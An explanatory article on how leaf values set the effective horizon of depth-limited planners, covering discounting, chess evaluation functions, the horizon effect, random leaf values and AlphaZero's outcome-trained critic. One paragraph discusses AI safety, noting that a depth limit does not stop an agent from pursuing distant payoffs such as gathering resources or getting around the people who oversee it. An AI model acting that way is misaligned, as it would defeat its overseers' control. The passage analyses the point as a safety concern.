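# Leaf values in depth-limited planning: how far ahead a planner looks when search stops early

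## What a leaf value does when search stops early

Planning, in artificial intelligence and control engineering, means choosing an action by first working out where it might lead. A planner is a procedure that runs sequences of actions through a model of the world and picks the first action of a good sequence. In most interesting problems, it can't run the sequences to the end. A chess game has too many continuations, and a truck on a motorway has no natural last step. The search therefore stops after some number of steps, at points called leaves, when most of the consequences have yet to arrive. The planner has to give each leaf a number, called the leaf value, that stands for whatever would follow it.

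The leaf value largely determines how far ahead the planner looks. A planner that searches only three steps can act on consequences hundreds of steps away if the leaf value is a good forecast of everything after the cutoff. If the value is zero at every leaf, the planner ignores everything after the third step.

Chess programmers call the function that supplies leaf values an evaluation function, and control engineers call it a terminal cost. The standard form of model predictive control, a control engineering method, solves a short planning problem, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the state it reaches. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, compares this method with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and other games. He finds the two architectures "very similar" because both optimise over a limited horizon that moves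 forward with time, and both approximate the value or cost of what lies beyond it.

### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. For a chess program the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

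A planner also needs a model. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines this as access to the environment's behaviour that one can query for any state and action, in any order. A planner can therefore try one line of play, go back to the start and try another, which an agent acting in the real world can't do because it can't take a move back.

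The return is the sum of the rewards from now on. If the process never ends, this sum can be infinite, so the usual practice is to discount later rewards by multiplying the reward on step k by γ^(k−1), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, a reward on the eighth step is multiplied by 0.95^7, or about 70%. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more farsighted.

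A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, each stroke gives a reward of −1, so the value of the ball's position is minus the number of strokes the player still needs. That number depends on the player's policy. From the tee, a player who only putts needs six strokes, while one who picks the better club each time needs three. The optimal value function, V*, gives the expected return from each state under the best policy.

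Search organises this as a tree. The current state is the root, the branches are actions and their possible outcomes, and the leaves are where the search stops. A rule called the backup carries leaf values and rewards back to the root. It takes the value of the best branch when the agent chooses, the probability-weighted average when chance decides, and the value of the branch worst for the agent when an opponent moves in a game. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a later chapter of the same textbook, adds that conventional search then picks the action with the best backed-up value and discards all the backed-up values.

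### The score of a plan

Write D for the search depth, the number of steps the planner simulates before it stops, and r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards on those steps. The score of a plan is

score = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γ^(D−1)·r_D + γ^D · (leaf value)

The last term carries the factor γ^D because the leaf lies D steps away. If outcomes are uncertain, the planner averages the score over them. Control engineers write the same expression with costs in place of rewards and minimize the total. Changing the sign turns one version into the other. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) uses the cost form for a simulated truck in motorway traffic.

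If the leaf value is exactly V*, a one-step search is enough. V* of the next state is the best return obtainable from there, so the immediate reward plus γ times V* of the next state is the best return obtainable after taking a given action. An action that maximizes this sum is optimal by definition.

A five-by-five grid from Sutton and Barto's chapter, with γ = 0.9, shows the effect. Any action from special square A gives a reward of 10 and any action from special square B gives 5, and both squares send the agent further down the grid. All other moves give 0, except that bumping into the edge gives a penalty of 1. A and B are in the top row with one square between them, and an agent on that middle square searches one step ahead. With zero leaf values, left, right and down all score 0, so the planner has no basis for choosing among them. The exact values are 24.4 for A, 19.4 for B and 19.8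 for the square below the agent. With those at the leaves, left scores 0.9 × 24.4 = 21.96, against 17.46 for right and 17.82 for down, and the planner correctly goes left. It does so even though the search ends before the agent receives the 10, and 14.4 of A's 24.4 comes from return trips to A later still.

Hamze and colleagues point out that with V* as terminal cost, the truncated problem has the same solution as the endless one at every depth from one step upwards, because the score formula is then the defining equation of V* written out several times. They require the discount factor to be the same in the search, at the leaf and in V* itself, and they require that no constraints on the system, such as safe distances to other vehicles, continue to bind beyond the cutoff. For two players, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives the matching result that a limited search still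 yields an optimal policy for the current position if the planner knows the value under optimal play of each position where it stops.

For large problems, nobody knows V*. Backgammon has about 10^20 states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving for its optimal values would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Planners therefore use approximate values, and searching deeper makes them rely on those values less. *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (2018), a paper on robots that handle objects in crowded spaces, explains that a planner ignores the value function at infinite depth and depends on it entirely at depth zero. At depths in between, the leaf value has a weight of γ^D, which shrinks slowly. With γ = 0.95, the weight is 86% after 3 steps and 36% after 20, and it falls below 1% only at 90. Few planners can search that deep. TD-Gammon,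 a backgammon program of grandmaster level from the 1990s, played better the deeper it searched, but with seconds per move it could only search selectively a few steps ahead, so it relied heavily on its leaf values.

### Where the numbers at the leaves come from

In classical search programs, people designed the leaf values by hand and search never changed them. Another method is the rollout, which simulates the rest of the episode from the leaf many times under a simple policy and averages the returns. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed exact values for 155 game and gridworld environments. In about two-thirds of them, an agent would act optimally by always picking the action with the highest expected return under purely random play from then on. The environments were deterministic and episodes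 ran to at most 200 steps, so the result may not hold in stochastic environments or longer episodes, but it suggests that a leaf value can be badly wrong as a forecast and still rank the actions correctly.

Most recent planners use a critic, which is a learned estimate of a value function. One way to train it, which produces an outcome-trained critic, is to wait until an episode is over and fit the critic to how the episode ended or to the full return that followed each state. The other way is bootstrapping, in which the training target for a state is the next reward plus γ times the critic's own current value for the next state, so the target is partly an estimate itself.

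A critic's estimates can reflect rewards many steps away, even when each bootstrapped target contains only one real reward. The maze experiment in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* shows how. The learner receives +1 at the goal and nothing anywhere else, and all its estimates begin at zero. The first successful episode changes only the estimate for the last step before the goal. In the second episode, the step before that one leads to a place with a positive estimate, so its own estimate rises too. Because each update looks one step ahead, the learner adds about one step of the route per episode. After about 25 episodes, it was close to optimal from the start square.

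### Search depth, critic horizon and effective horizon

People use "horizon" for several different quantities, which causes much of the confusion about how far a planner looks. Search depth, D, is the number of steps the planner simulates. The critic horizon, h, is the number of steps past the leaf that the critic's training target covers, either through real rewards or through another estimate that already includes them. The effective horizon is how far ahead a reward can be and still change the action the planner picks, using both search and the leaf value.

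If the leaf values are zero, the effective horizon is the search depth D. If they come from a fixed-horizon critic, which is trained to predict the rewards of exactly h further steps, the effective horizon is at most D + h. If the critic predicts all future rewards, only the discount factor and the critic's accuracy limit the horizon.

The usual scale for that last limit is 1/(1−γ). A reward of 1 on every step, for ever, adds up to 1/(1−γ) after discounting, which is 20 for γ = 0.95. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) also interprets the discount factor as the chance that the process survives each step. At γ = 0.95, a robot has a 5% chance of breaking down at each step and lasts 20 steps on average. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use this scale to study which discount factor suits which task. Their agent collected 40 rewards scattered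 around two centres in a grid. It did best with γ = 0.938, a horizon of about 16 steps, when the rewards lay close together, and with γ = 0.969, a horizon of about 32 steps, when they lay further apart.

1/(1−γ) gives a scale for how far ahead a planner looks, but rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.95, the first 20 steps hold only 64% of the total discount weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a share ε of the weight, which is log_γ ε rounded up. At γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, this is 90 steps.

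The term "effective horizon" is used inconsistently in the literature. Samiei and colleagues use it for 1/(1−γ) itself. Laidlaw and colleagues use it for a property of the problem, not of any planner: roughly, how many steps of exhaustive search are needed before random rollouts at the leaves are good enough to find the best action.

### One now or ten later

Suppose a planner with γ = 0.95 and a search depth of 3 can choose action A or action B, and choosing one rules out the other. Action A gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Action B gives nothing for seven steps and a reward of 10 on the eighth.

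With zero leaf values, the planner picks A, which scores 1, over B, which scores 0 because the search ends five steps before B's reward. With exact leaf values, the leaf on B's branch is worth 0.95^4 × 10 = 8.15, because the reward is on the fifth step past it. Discounting that by three more steps gives B a score of 0.95^7 × 10 = 6.98, so the planner picks B. A critic must cover at least five steps past the leaf to change the choice to B, because one that covers four stops at step seven and leaves B's score at 0.

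| Search depth | What the leaf value covers | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | nothing | 1 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 4 further steps | 1 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 5 further steps | 1 | 6.98 | B |
| 7 | nothing | 1 | 0 | A |
| 8 | nothing | 1 | 6.98 | B |
| 1 | everything | 1 | 6.98 | B |

The planner with zero leaf values misses B's reward even if it searches again at every step. That reward would come within range of a three-step search after five steps, but by then the planner has already taken A.

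With exact leaf values, the planner still chooses the reward of 10 if it arrives by the 45th step, when its discounted value is 1.05. On the 46th step that value is 0.99, and the planner chooses A. A reward of 100 could arrive as late as step 90. The effective horizon therefore depends on the size of the distant reward as well as on γ, and here it is more than twice the 20 steps given by the usual scale.

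A search cutoff can hide losses as easily as rewards. In one of Samiei and colleagues' examples, the left path gives a reward of 10 immediately, while the right path gives 0, then 50, then −50. At γ = 0.9 the right path is worth 45 − 40.5 = 4.5, so left is correct. A planner with zero leaf values chooses left at depth 1, where it compares 10 with 0. Searching to depth 2 makes the decision worse, because the planner now counts the gain of 45 but not the loss that follows, so it chooses right. At depth 3 it counts the loss too and chooses left again.

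A depth limit fixes D but not h, so it does not by itself keep an agent short-sighted. This matters for AI safety because some people have seen such a limit as a safeguard. An agent that gives no weight to distant outcomes has little reason to spend effort on plans that pay off late, such as gathering resources or getting around the people who oversee it. But in the third row of the table, where the search is as short as in the first, the planner gives up a certain 1 for a reward five steps past the point where its search ends. With an outcome-trained critic at the leaves, a three-step planner could pursue payoffs about as distant as the critic's training episodes were long.

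## Chess evaluation functions

Chess was one of the first problems for which anyone worked out a leaf value in detail. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) first explained why a program needs one. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A machine that examined one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A dictionary of correct moves is also impractical, because it would need an entry for each of about 10^43 positions. Shannon therefore proposed that the machine look a few moves ahead, give each position it reached an approximate score, and play the move that led to the best score it could force.

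### Shannon's formula

Shannon's scheme uses minimax, the backup rule for two opponents, which takes the highest score at White's turns and the lowest at Black's. In his example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

Programmers count search depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. At the last ply Shannon's program scores the position with a weighted sum, in which Δ stands for White's number minus Black's:

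score = 200·ΔK + 9·ΔQ + 5·ΔR + 3·(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP + 0.1·ΔM − 0.5·(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + …

The first six letters stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for three kinds of weak pawn: doubled, backward and isolated. M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The score is measured in pawns. The king's 200 only has to exceed everything else combined, so that no amount of material can make up for a checkmate. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 his own rough estimates and said that many other terms belonged in the sum.

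In an example endgame, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on e6 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. Neither side is attacking anything.

| Term | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks (5 each) | 1 | 0 | +5.0 |
| Knights (3 each) | 0 | 1 | −3.0 |
| Pawns (1 each) | 3 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Isolated pawns (−0.5 each) | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
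| Legal moves (0.1 each) | 20 | 17 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | +1.8 |

The formula puts White ahead by almost two pawns. It contains no information about how White might win, or whether White can.

Material works as a forecast in chess because an advantage in it lasts, although it isn't the goal of the game and a player can win with less of it. Captured pieces don't come back, except when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes a new piece. If White wins a rook now, White will probably still be a rook ahead in 20 moves and can use that advantage to win more material or give mate. Shannon wanted the formula to measure this kind of advantage, which outlasts the lines of play the machine can calculate, and he left short-lived tactical matters to the search. He claimed only "a kind of statistical validity" for such rules and thought that a counterexample probably existed for every one.

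An exact evaluation of chess would have only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss. Shannon's evaluation function has a nearly continuous range, which he thought was right for practical play. Between perfect players, any winning advantage is as good as mate in one, but real players make mistakes, and a player who is a queen ahead can make more of them and still win than a player who is a pawn ahead.

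A formula like this also limits what the search can find. Shannon expected his machine to sacrifice a queen readily if the gain came within its search depth. Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives a combination that begins with a queen sacrifice and ends in mate 19 plies later. The best programs of the time searched about five plies, and at that depth a material count shows a lost queen with no compensation.

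Berliner found a subtler failure in an endgame where White is a pawn ahead. The programs' evaluation functions gave a higher score to a centralised king, so White's king would go to the centre. Every king move from there lowered the score, so the program would shuffle the king back and forth, choosing the moves that lowered the score least. The winning plan was to walk the king round the edge of the board and attack Black's pawns, which meant giving up some centralisation first.

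### The horizon effect

A program that stops its search at a fixed depth can also improve its score by delaying a loss until after the cutoff. Berliner named this the horizon effect. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Friedel (2020) replays Berliner's main example in modern notation.

A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat only to b3, where Black's other pawn can trap it by advancing to c4. The bishop is lost whatever White does, and a human player would accept this and get what they could for it. Suppose the program searches three plies, then follows any captures to their end before scoring the position.

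The search first tries 1.Bb3. Black replies 1…c4, and White makes some third-ply move. White then loses the bishop in the captures that follow, so the score is about −3.

The program then tries 1.e5, a pawn move that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level. Black's better reply is 1…dxe5, which wins a pawn. White plays 2.Bb3, the third and last ply. Black's next move, 2…c4, would win the bishop, but it falls on the fourth ply, and the extra search doesn't include it because it isn't a capture. The program therefore counts the bishop as safe, scores the line at about −1, and plays 1.e5, which loses a pawn without saving the bishop.

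On the next turn the bishop is still in trouble, and the program finds another delay in 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which trades a rook for a bishop. By Shannon's weights the trade loses two points, which is less than the three for losing the bishop. White then loses the bishop anyway, for a total loss of about six points instead of three. Berliner had watched programs repeat this for five or six consecutive moves and turn a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

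Friedel adds a case where Black can win easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s instead blocked the attacking bishop with four pawns, one after another, and the game ended in a draw.

Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which the program takes a gain too early because the gain would otherwise fall beyond the cutoff. In one of his endgames, White has a pawn close to promotion. Pushing it at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, which a three-ply search counts as a gain. If White made two bishop moves first, the knight could not stop the pawn from becoming a queen, but that result lies deeper than three plies.

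Replanning after every move doesn't repair either error. The program discovers that the threat remains only after it has given up the pawn.

### Quiescence search

Shannon had already recognized that a material count is meaningless in the middle of a queen exchange, when White is briefly a queen ahead. He proposed a test for quiet positions, which fails if any piece is attacked by a less valuable piece or by more pieces than defend it, or if there is a check. The program would follow each line until the position passed the test, for at least two moves and at most about ten.

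Later programs turned this into quiescence search. At the normal cutoff, the program continues with captures only and scores the positions where they run out. The side to move may instead accept the current score, because captures are optional. Suppose a one-ply search ends with a queen taking a defended rook. Counting material at that point gives +5. Quiescence search includes the recapture, which loses the queen, worth 9, so the line scores −4 and the program doesn't take the rook.

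Quiescence search makes the search depth vary with the position. It fixes the most obvious errors with little extra computation, because most positions offer few captures. However, the program considers far fewer moves once the main search ends. Berliner's trapped bishop shows that a program can still push a loss past the cutoff if the decisive move is a quiet pawn move.

The programmer Richard Greenblatt had tried extending each new best line by two more plies to check it. That catches the threat to the bishop, but Berliner pointed out that it misses threats that take two moves to carry out. He instead used the same rules for choosing moves throughout the search. His program, CAPS-II, examined so few moves per position that it regularly searched ten plies deep. It solved tactical problems that other programs could not, but it played full games poorly, partly because it lacked the positional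 knowledge to score quiet positions.

Modern programs combine quiescence search with extra depth in forcing lines. The Chessprogramming wiki, an online reference for chess programmers, lists deeper search after checks among the remedies for the horizon effect. Greater speed has also helped. Friedel wanted readers to play his rook ending against a 1983-style program, but the browser-based program he used still won the position with only a thousandth of a second per move.

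### How programs came to learn their weights

Shannon set his weights by judgement. He considered a second program that would vary them and keep the values that won the most games, but he doubted that the methods he could think of were practical.

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that improved through learning. It scored leaves with a weighted sum much like Shannon's. During play, it compared the sum's direct score for a position with the score backed up by a search from that position. It then adjusted the weights to bring the direct score closer to the searched one, an early form of bootstrapping.

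Samuel's method did not use the result of the game, so a formula that scored every position the same would have passed the comparison perfectly, because its direct and searched scores would always agree. He guarded against this by giving the piece count a large, fixed weight. The other weights then had to stay consistent with the piece count, which does predict the result.

Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver used game results to train KnightCap, a chess program of the late 1990s. A minimax score is always the score of the leaf at the end of the best line for both sides, so their method, TD-Leaf, changes the searched score by changing the evaluation of that leaf. After each game, it lists these leaf scores in order, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1, and puts the game's result at the end. It then moves each score towards the ones that came after it. A parameter λ between 0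 and 1 sets how much later changes in score count.

Suppose the scores in a short game were 0.1 and then 0.3, and the program won, which counts as 1. The changes are +0.2 and +0.7, and the update raises the first leaf's score in proportion to 0.2 + λ × 0.7. With λ = 0 that is 0.2, so the update depends only on the next score, which is pure bootstrapping. With λ = 1 it is 0.9, the whole distance to the final result, and the evaluation becomes an outcome-trained critic. KnightCap used λ = 0.7, which gives 0.69. It began with ordinary piece values and nearly all its other weights at zero, and its rating on an internet chess server rose from about 1650 to 2150 in about 300 games.

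Stockfish, for years among the strongest chess programs, used only a formula with hand-designed terms until 2020. It then adopted a small neural network called NNUE, a type Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish scores millions of positions per second, so the network must run very quickly. Most moves change only a few of the network's inputs, so the program keeps the totals of the large first layer from the previous position and adds or subtracts the few numbers that differ, instead of recomputing them. Stockfish had dropped the hand-written formula entirely by version 16.1, in 2024.

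Stockfish's developers train these networks on a blend of search scores and game results. Much of the data comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, whose own value network learned from the results of self-play. For each position the target has the form

target = w · (expected result implied by the search score) + (1 − w) · (actual result)

with a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the search score implies 0.7, the game was drawn and w is 0.75, the target is 0.65. The search score usually has the larger weight. It carries less noise than the result, which may depend on a blunder 50 moves later, but it also carries over any errors of the program that produced it.

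Both parts of the training target, the search score and the game result, extend the effective horizon. If a network learns to reproduce the score of a ten-ply search, a program that searches 20 plies and applies the network at the leaves takes account of some consequences 30 plies away. It also takes account of some later ones, because the leaf values in the ten-ply search already reflected play beyond those ten plies. The game result reflects every move to the end of the game.

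Stockfish's score now has a defined relation to the chance of winning. Since version 15.1, in 2022, the developers have scaled it so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning from that position when Stockfish plays itself. They fit an S-shaped curve to its games:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^((a − v)/b))

Here v is the score, a is the score at which the chance of winning is 50%, and b sets how steep the curve is. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, a score of 0 gives a 2% chance of winning, 1.5 gives 88% and 2 gives 98%. The same curve with the sign of v reversed gives the chance of losing, and the remainder is the chance of a draw, which is 96% at a score of 0. The score is now a forecast of the result between two very strong players, though it still looks like a count of pawns.

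### Exact leaf values in the endgame

For positions with few pieces, chess programs can look up the result in an endgame tablebase instead of forecasting it. A tablebase stores the exact result of every position with a given set of pieces. The programmer builds it backwards, first listing all the checkmates, then marking every position where a player can move directly into one as a win for that player. The next step marks as lost every position where all moves lead to a position already marked as won for the opponent. The marking continues until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

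Complete tables exist for all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The longest forced mate in them takes 549 moves. Partial work on eight-piece endings has found a forced win of at least 584 moves. These figures ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which turns many such wins into draws. Even so, a program that looks one ply ahead and reads the table can play toward a checkmate more than 1,000 plies away.

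Exact results can still be a poor guide if they record only "win", "draw" or "loss". A player with a won position often has several moves that keep the win. These moves all score the same, so a program that picks among them at random may never get closer to mate. Tables therefore also store a distance, such as the number of moves to mate. A discount factor below 1 would have the same effect, since a quicker win would score higher.

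Shannon's example of an exact evaluation was Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles and whoever takes the last object wins. The evaluation rule counts the ones in each column when the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the middle column has an odd count, so the player to move can win by taking two from the first pile, which leaves 1, 4 and 5 and makes every count even. A one-ply search with this rule plays perfectly. Shannon doubted that anyone would ever find such a rule for chess.

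### Zero and random leaf values

In chess, a score of 0 means a draw, so with zero leaf values only a checkmate or a draw inside the search can affect the program's choice. For most of a game, no forced mate is within the search depth. A program that searches five plies with zero leaf values would give the same score to keeping its queen and giving it away, unless one of the two led to mate within those five plies.

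Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the evaluation function with random numbers. At a depth of one ply, this amounts to choosing moves at random, but they found that play became much stronger as the search went deeper.

Deeper search also finds more checkmates, which could have explained the improvement by itself. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, Beal and Smith controlled for this with a second player that searched to the same depth but scored every unfinished leaf as 0 and broke ties at random. Material decided the few games that were stopped at the 200-move limit. The wiki reports that a five-ply search won all 100 games against a random player, but it doesn't make clear whether the winner used random or zero leaf values. In the forum thread *random evaluation perturbation factor* (Ras, Isenberg and Claessens), the programmer Gerd Isenberg says that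 the player with zero leaf values lost badly to the one with random leaf values, and by more at greater depths.

This happens because minimax over random leaf values favours positions where the program has many moves and its opponent has few. Suppose White searches two plies and gives each leaf a random number between 0 and 1. Black will choose the lowest number available. The lowest of m random numbers averages 1/(m+1), so a move that leaves Black 30 replies scores about 0.03 on average, and one that leaves only four scores 0.2. White therefore tends to choose moves that restrict Black. In a deeper search, White also chooses the highest of n numbers at its own turns, which averages n/(n+1), so the search also favours lines that leave White many moves. A player with many moves usually has strong pieces on good squares. Checks also score well because they leave few legal replies.

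Levene and Fenner proved a version of this in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*. They say one move dominates another if, at every later turn, it gives Black no more choices and White no fewer. If positions at the same level below a given move all have the same number of continuations, the search is at least as likely to pick a dominating move as the move it dominates, and strictly more likely if the two moves differ in the number of choices at any later turn. They could show that deeper search helps only under further assumptions, including that every move is either good or bad and that good moves keep giving White a large enough advantage in choices further down the tree.

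Beal gave the same explanation in *An Answer*, part of a published exchange (Kaindl and Beal, 1994). He expected the effect in nearly all games that people enjoy. He considered Go a partial exception because both players have about the same number of moves whatever happens. He also suggested that for very deep searches, random leaf values might work better than counting legal moves at the leaves, because with random values the result depends on the number of choices at every level of the tree.

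In another experiment, Beal and Smith kept the material count and added a random number worth less than a pawn. According to the wiki, at five plies this player scored 63% against one that used material alone. When both players also used quiescence search for the material count, it scored 97%. A material count leaves many quiet moves tied, and the random number broke those ties in favour of mobility.

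A chess program plays worse with no leaf values than with meaningless ones, at least when it backs up values by minimax and mobility matters in the game. In a proposition attached to his doctoral thesis, *The nature of minimax search* (1999), Beal claims more generally that minimax search on any numbers beats random play.

### When deeper search chooses worse moves

In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and Beal independently discovered that there are infinitely many games in which deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions, according to Zuckerman et al. Researchers call this game-tree pathology.

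Nau's model is a tree in which every position has the same number of moves and every leaf is a win or a loss independently of the others. The evaluation function's errors are also independent of each other. Nau showed that if these errors are more frequent than a certain low threshold, searching deeper lowers the chance of choosing a correct move towards that of a random choice. This holds as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game, where the values would be exact.

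A small calculation shows how the information in the leaf values is lost. Suppose each position has two moves (b = 2) and the evaluation function marks each leaf as lost for the player to move with a probability of 45%. One level up, a position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, which has a probability of 0.55², or 30%. One level further up, the probability is 0.70², or 49%. It continues to alternate between lower and higher values, with growing swings. Ten levels above the leaves, 87% of positions are lost for the player to move, and after 12 levels 97% are. Nearly all the moves at that level have the same score, so the program has to choose among them at random. The probability stays constant only if it starts at the solution of (1 − x)² = x, which is about 38.2%.

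Zuckerman et al. note that in popular games such as chess, programs that searched deeper almost always played better. According to *Pathology in Heuristic Search*, the usual explanation for why early models predicted the opposite is that they left out the similarity between neighbouring positions. In chess, a position where White is a rook ahead mostly leads to other positions where White is a rook ahead. Wins therefore come in clusters, and a single wrong leaf is less likely to change the score that reaches the root. The same work, a summary of a doctoral thesis, offers another explanation that doesn't need this similarity. It gives positions real-number values instead of just a win or loss, and also examines how the number of possible scores affects the result.

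Levene and Fenner suspect that Nau's uniform branching is also part of the cause, and they cite work in which the pathology disappears when the number of moves follows a geometric distribution across positions. They also describe Schrüfer's model of trees with uniform branching, in which deeper search reduces errors if the probability that a position has exactly one winning move is less than 1/b, where b is the number of moves per position. With 30 moves, that is about 3%. When only one move wins, one wrong score is enough to hide the win, because the program has no other winning move to find.

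## How AlphaZero and MuZero learn their leaf values

Shannon could build a leaf value out of piece counts because material predicts the result of a chess game. Go has no equally simple count, and for years the strongest Go programs relied on rollouts with fast, partly random moves. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a rollout with a critic. From a leaf it played one fast game to the end, with a result z of +1 or −1. It also ran a value network, a neural network trained to predict the winner. The leaf value was

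leaf value = (1 − λ) · (network's estimate) + λ · z

with λ = 0.5. If the network's estimate was 0.4 and the fast game ended in a loss, the leaf value was 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo compared this mixture with versions that used only the network or only the rollouts. The mixture won at least 95% of its games against the other versions, although the network alone already beat every earlier Go program. The two parts had different faults, since a rollout reaches the real end of the game through weak moves, while the network's estimate reflects stronger play but can be wrong about a particular position. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, dropped the rollouts, and so did AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi.

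### One simulation in AlphaZero

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree unevenly rather than to a fixed depth. Each simulation usually adds one position to the tree. Silver, Hubert and colleagues ran 800 simulations for every move in training (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that are already in the tree. At each position it selects the move with the highest

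Q + c · P · √N / (1 + m)

Here Q is the average value from earlier simulations that went through the move, and P is the probability the network gave the move before any search. N is the number of earlier simulations through the position, m is the number through the move, and c sets how much the search explores. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style program that uses this rule with c = 1.5.

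Suppose N is 16. Move A has Q = 0.20, P = 0.5 and 9 earlier simulations, so it scores 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.50. Move B has Q = 0.10, P = 0.3 and 3 earlier simulations, so it scores 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.55. The search follows B despite its lower Q because B has had fewer simulations.

When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position as a leaf and runs the network on it once. The network returns probabilities for the possible next moves and a leaf value v between −1 and 1. If the game is over at the leaf, the program uses the actual result instead of v.

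The program then carries v back along the path and includes it in each move's average Q. It reverses the sign at each ply, because a good position for one player is bad for the other. If the leaf is worth 0.50 to the player who chose B, B's average rises from 0.10 to (3 × 0.10 + 0.50)/4 = 0.20. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most simulations. In training, it instead picks each move with probability proportional to its simulation count, so that its games vary.

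AlphaZero averages leaf values, whereas older chess programs back them up with minimax. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks, which can make large errors on individual positions. Minimax carries the largest errors to the root, while averaging lets many of them cancel. If ten positions are all worth 0 and the network wrongly gives one a value of 0.9, their maximum is 0.9 but their unweighted average is 0.09. AlphaZero's average gives the overrated position more weight, because selection sends extra simulations towards it. But those simulations also evaluate positions beyond it, which can expose the mistake.

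Running a large network at every leaf is slow. AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 chess positions per second, while the 2016 version of Stockfish, which used a hand-designed formula, evaluated 70 million. AlphaZero still lost none of the 100 games they played at one minute per move.

### Training on the final result

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights and learns only from games the program plays against itself. The program stores every position with the share of simulations each move received. When the game ends, it labels each position with the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the point of view of the player to move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) still uses this target for its standard version of the algorithm.

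Training then adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c·‖θ‖²

The first term trains the leaf value. The second moves the network's move probabilities p towards the shares π from the search. The third keeps the network's weights θ small, and its constant c is unrelated to the c in the selection rule.

Because v is trained with squared error, it learns to predict the average result. Suppose the program wins 50% of its games from positions of a certain kind, draws 30% and loses 20%. The squared error is smallest when v equals the mean result, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. But v would also be 0.3 if the program won 30% of the games and drew 70%. Braun's network therefore predicts the chances of a win, draw and loss separately, and so do newer networks for Leela Chess Zero, according to Haque (2021).

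One late blunder can change the label of every earlier position in a game, so the network can learn a sensible average only from many games with similar positions. AlphaZero's chess training used 44 million games.

The training target determines the critic horizon. Board games give no rewards before the end, and AlphaZero doesn't discount (γ = 1), so the return from any position is the final result, z. The target therefore covers every remaining move, however long the game lasts. For a position on move 10 of a game that ends on move 70, that is 60 moves. The leaf value is a forecast of the final result wherever the search stops. Even a one-ply search with this critic would choose moves by their expected effect on that result, though how well it chose them would depend on the critic's accuracy.

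Some training games never reach a natural end. AlphaZero's developers stopped chess and shogi games that ran too long and scored them as draws. Braun limits games to 250 plies and labels an unfinished game with the value of a fresh search from its last position. To test this label, he let some games continue past the limit and compared the search value and a forecast based on material with the eventual results. Late in training, the search value had a mean squared probability error of 0.193, against 0.388 for the material forecast. To save time, his program also resigns games that seem hopeless, which could label positions as lost when it would have won or drawn from them. It therefore plays 20% of games to the end and sets its resignation threshold according to how often it wins or draws games it would have resigned.

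### What the final result leaves out

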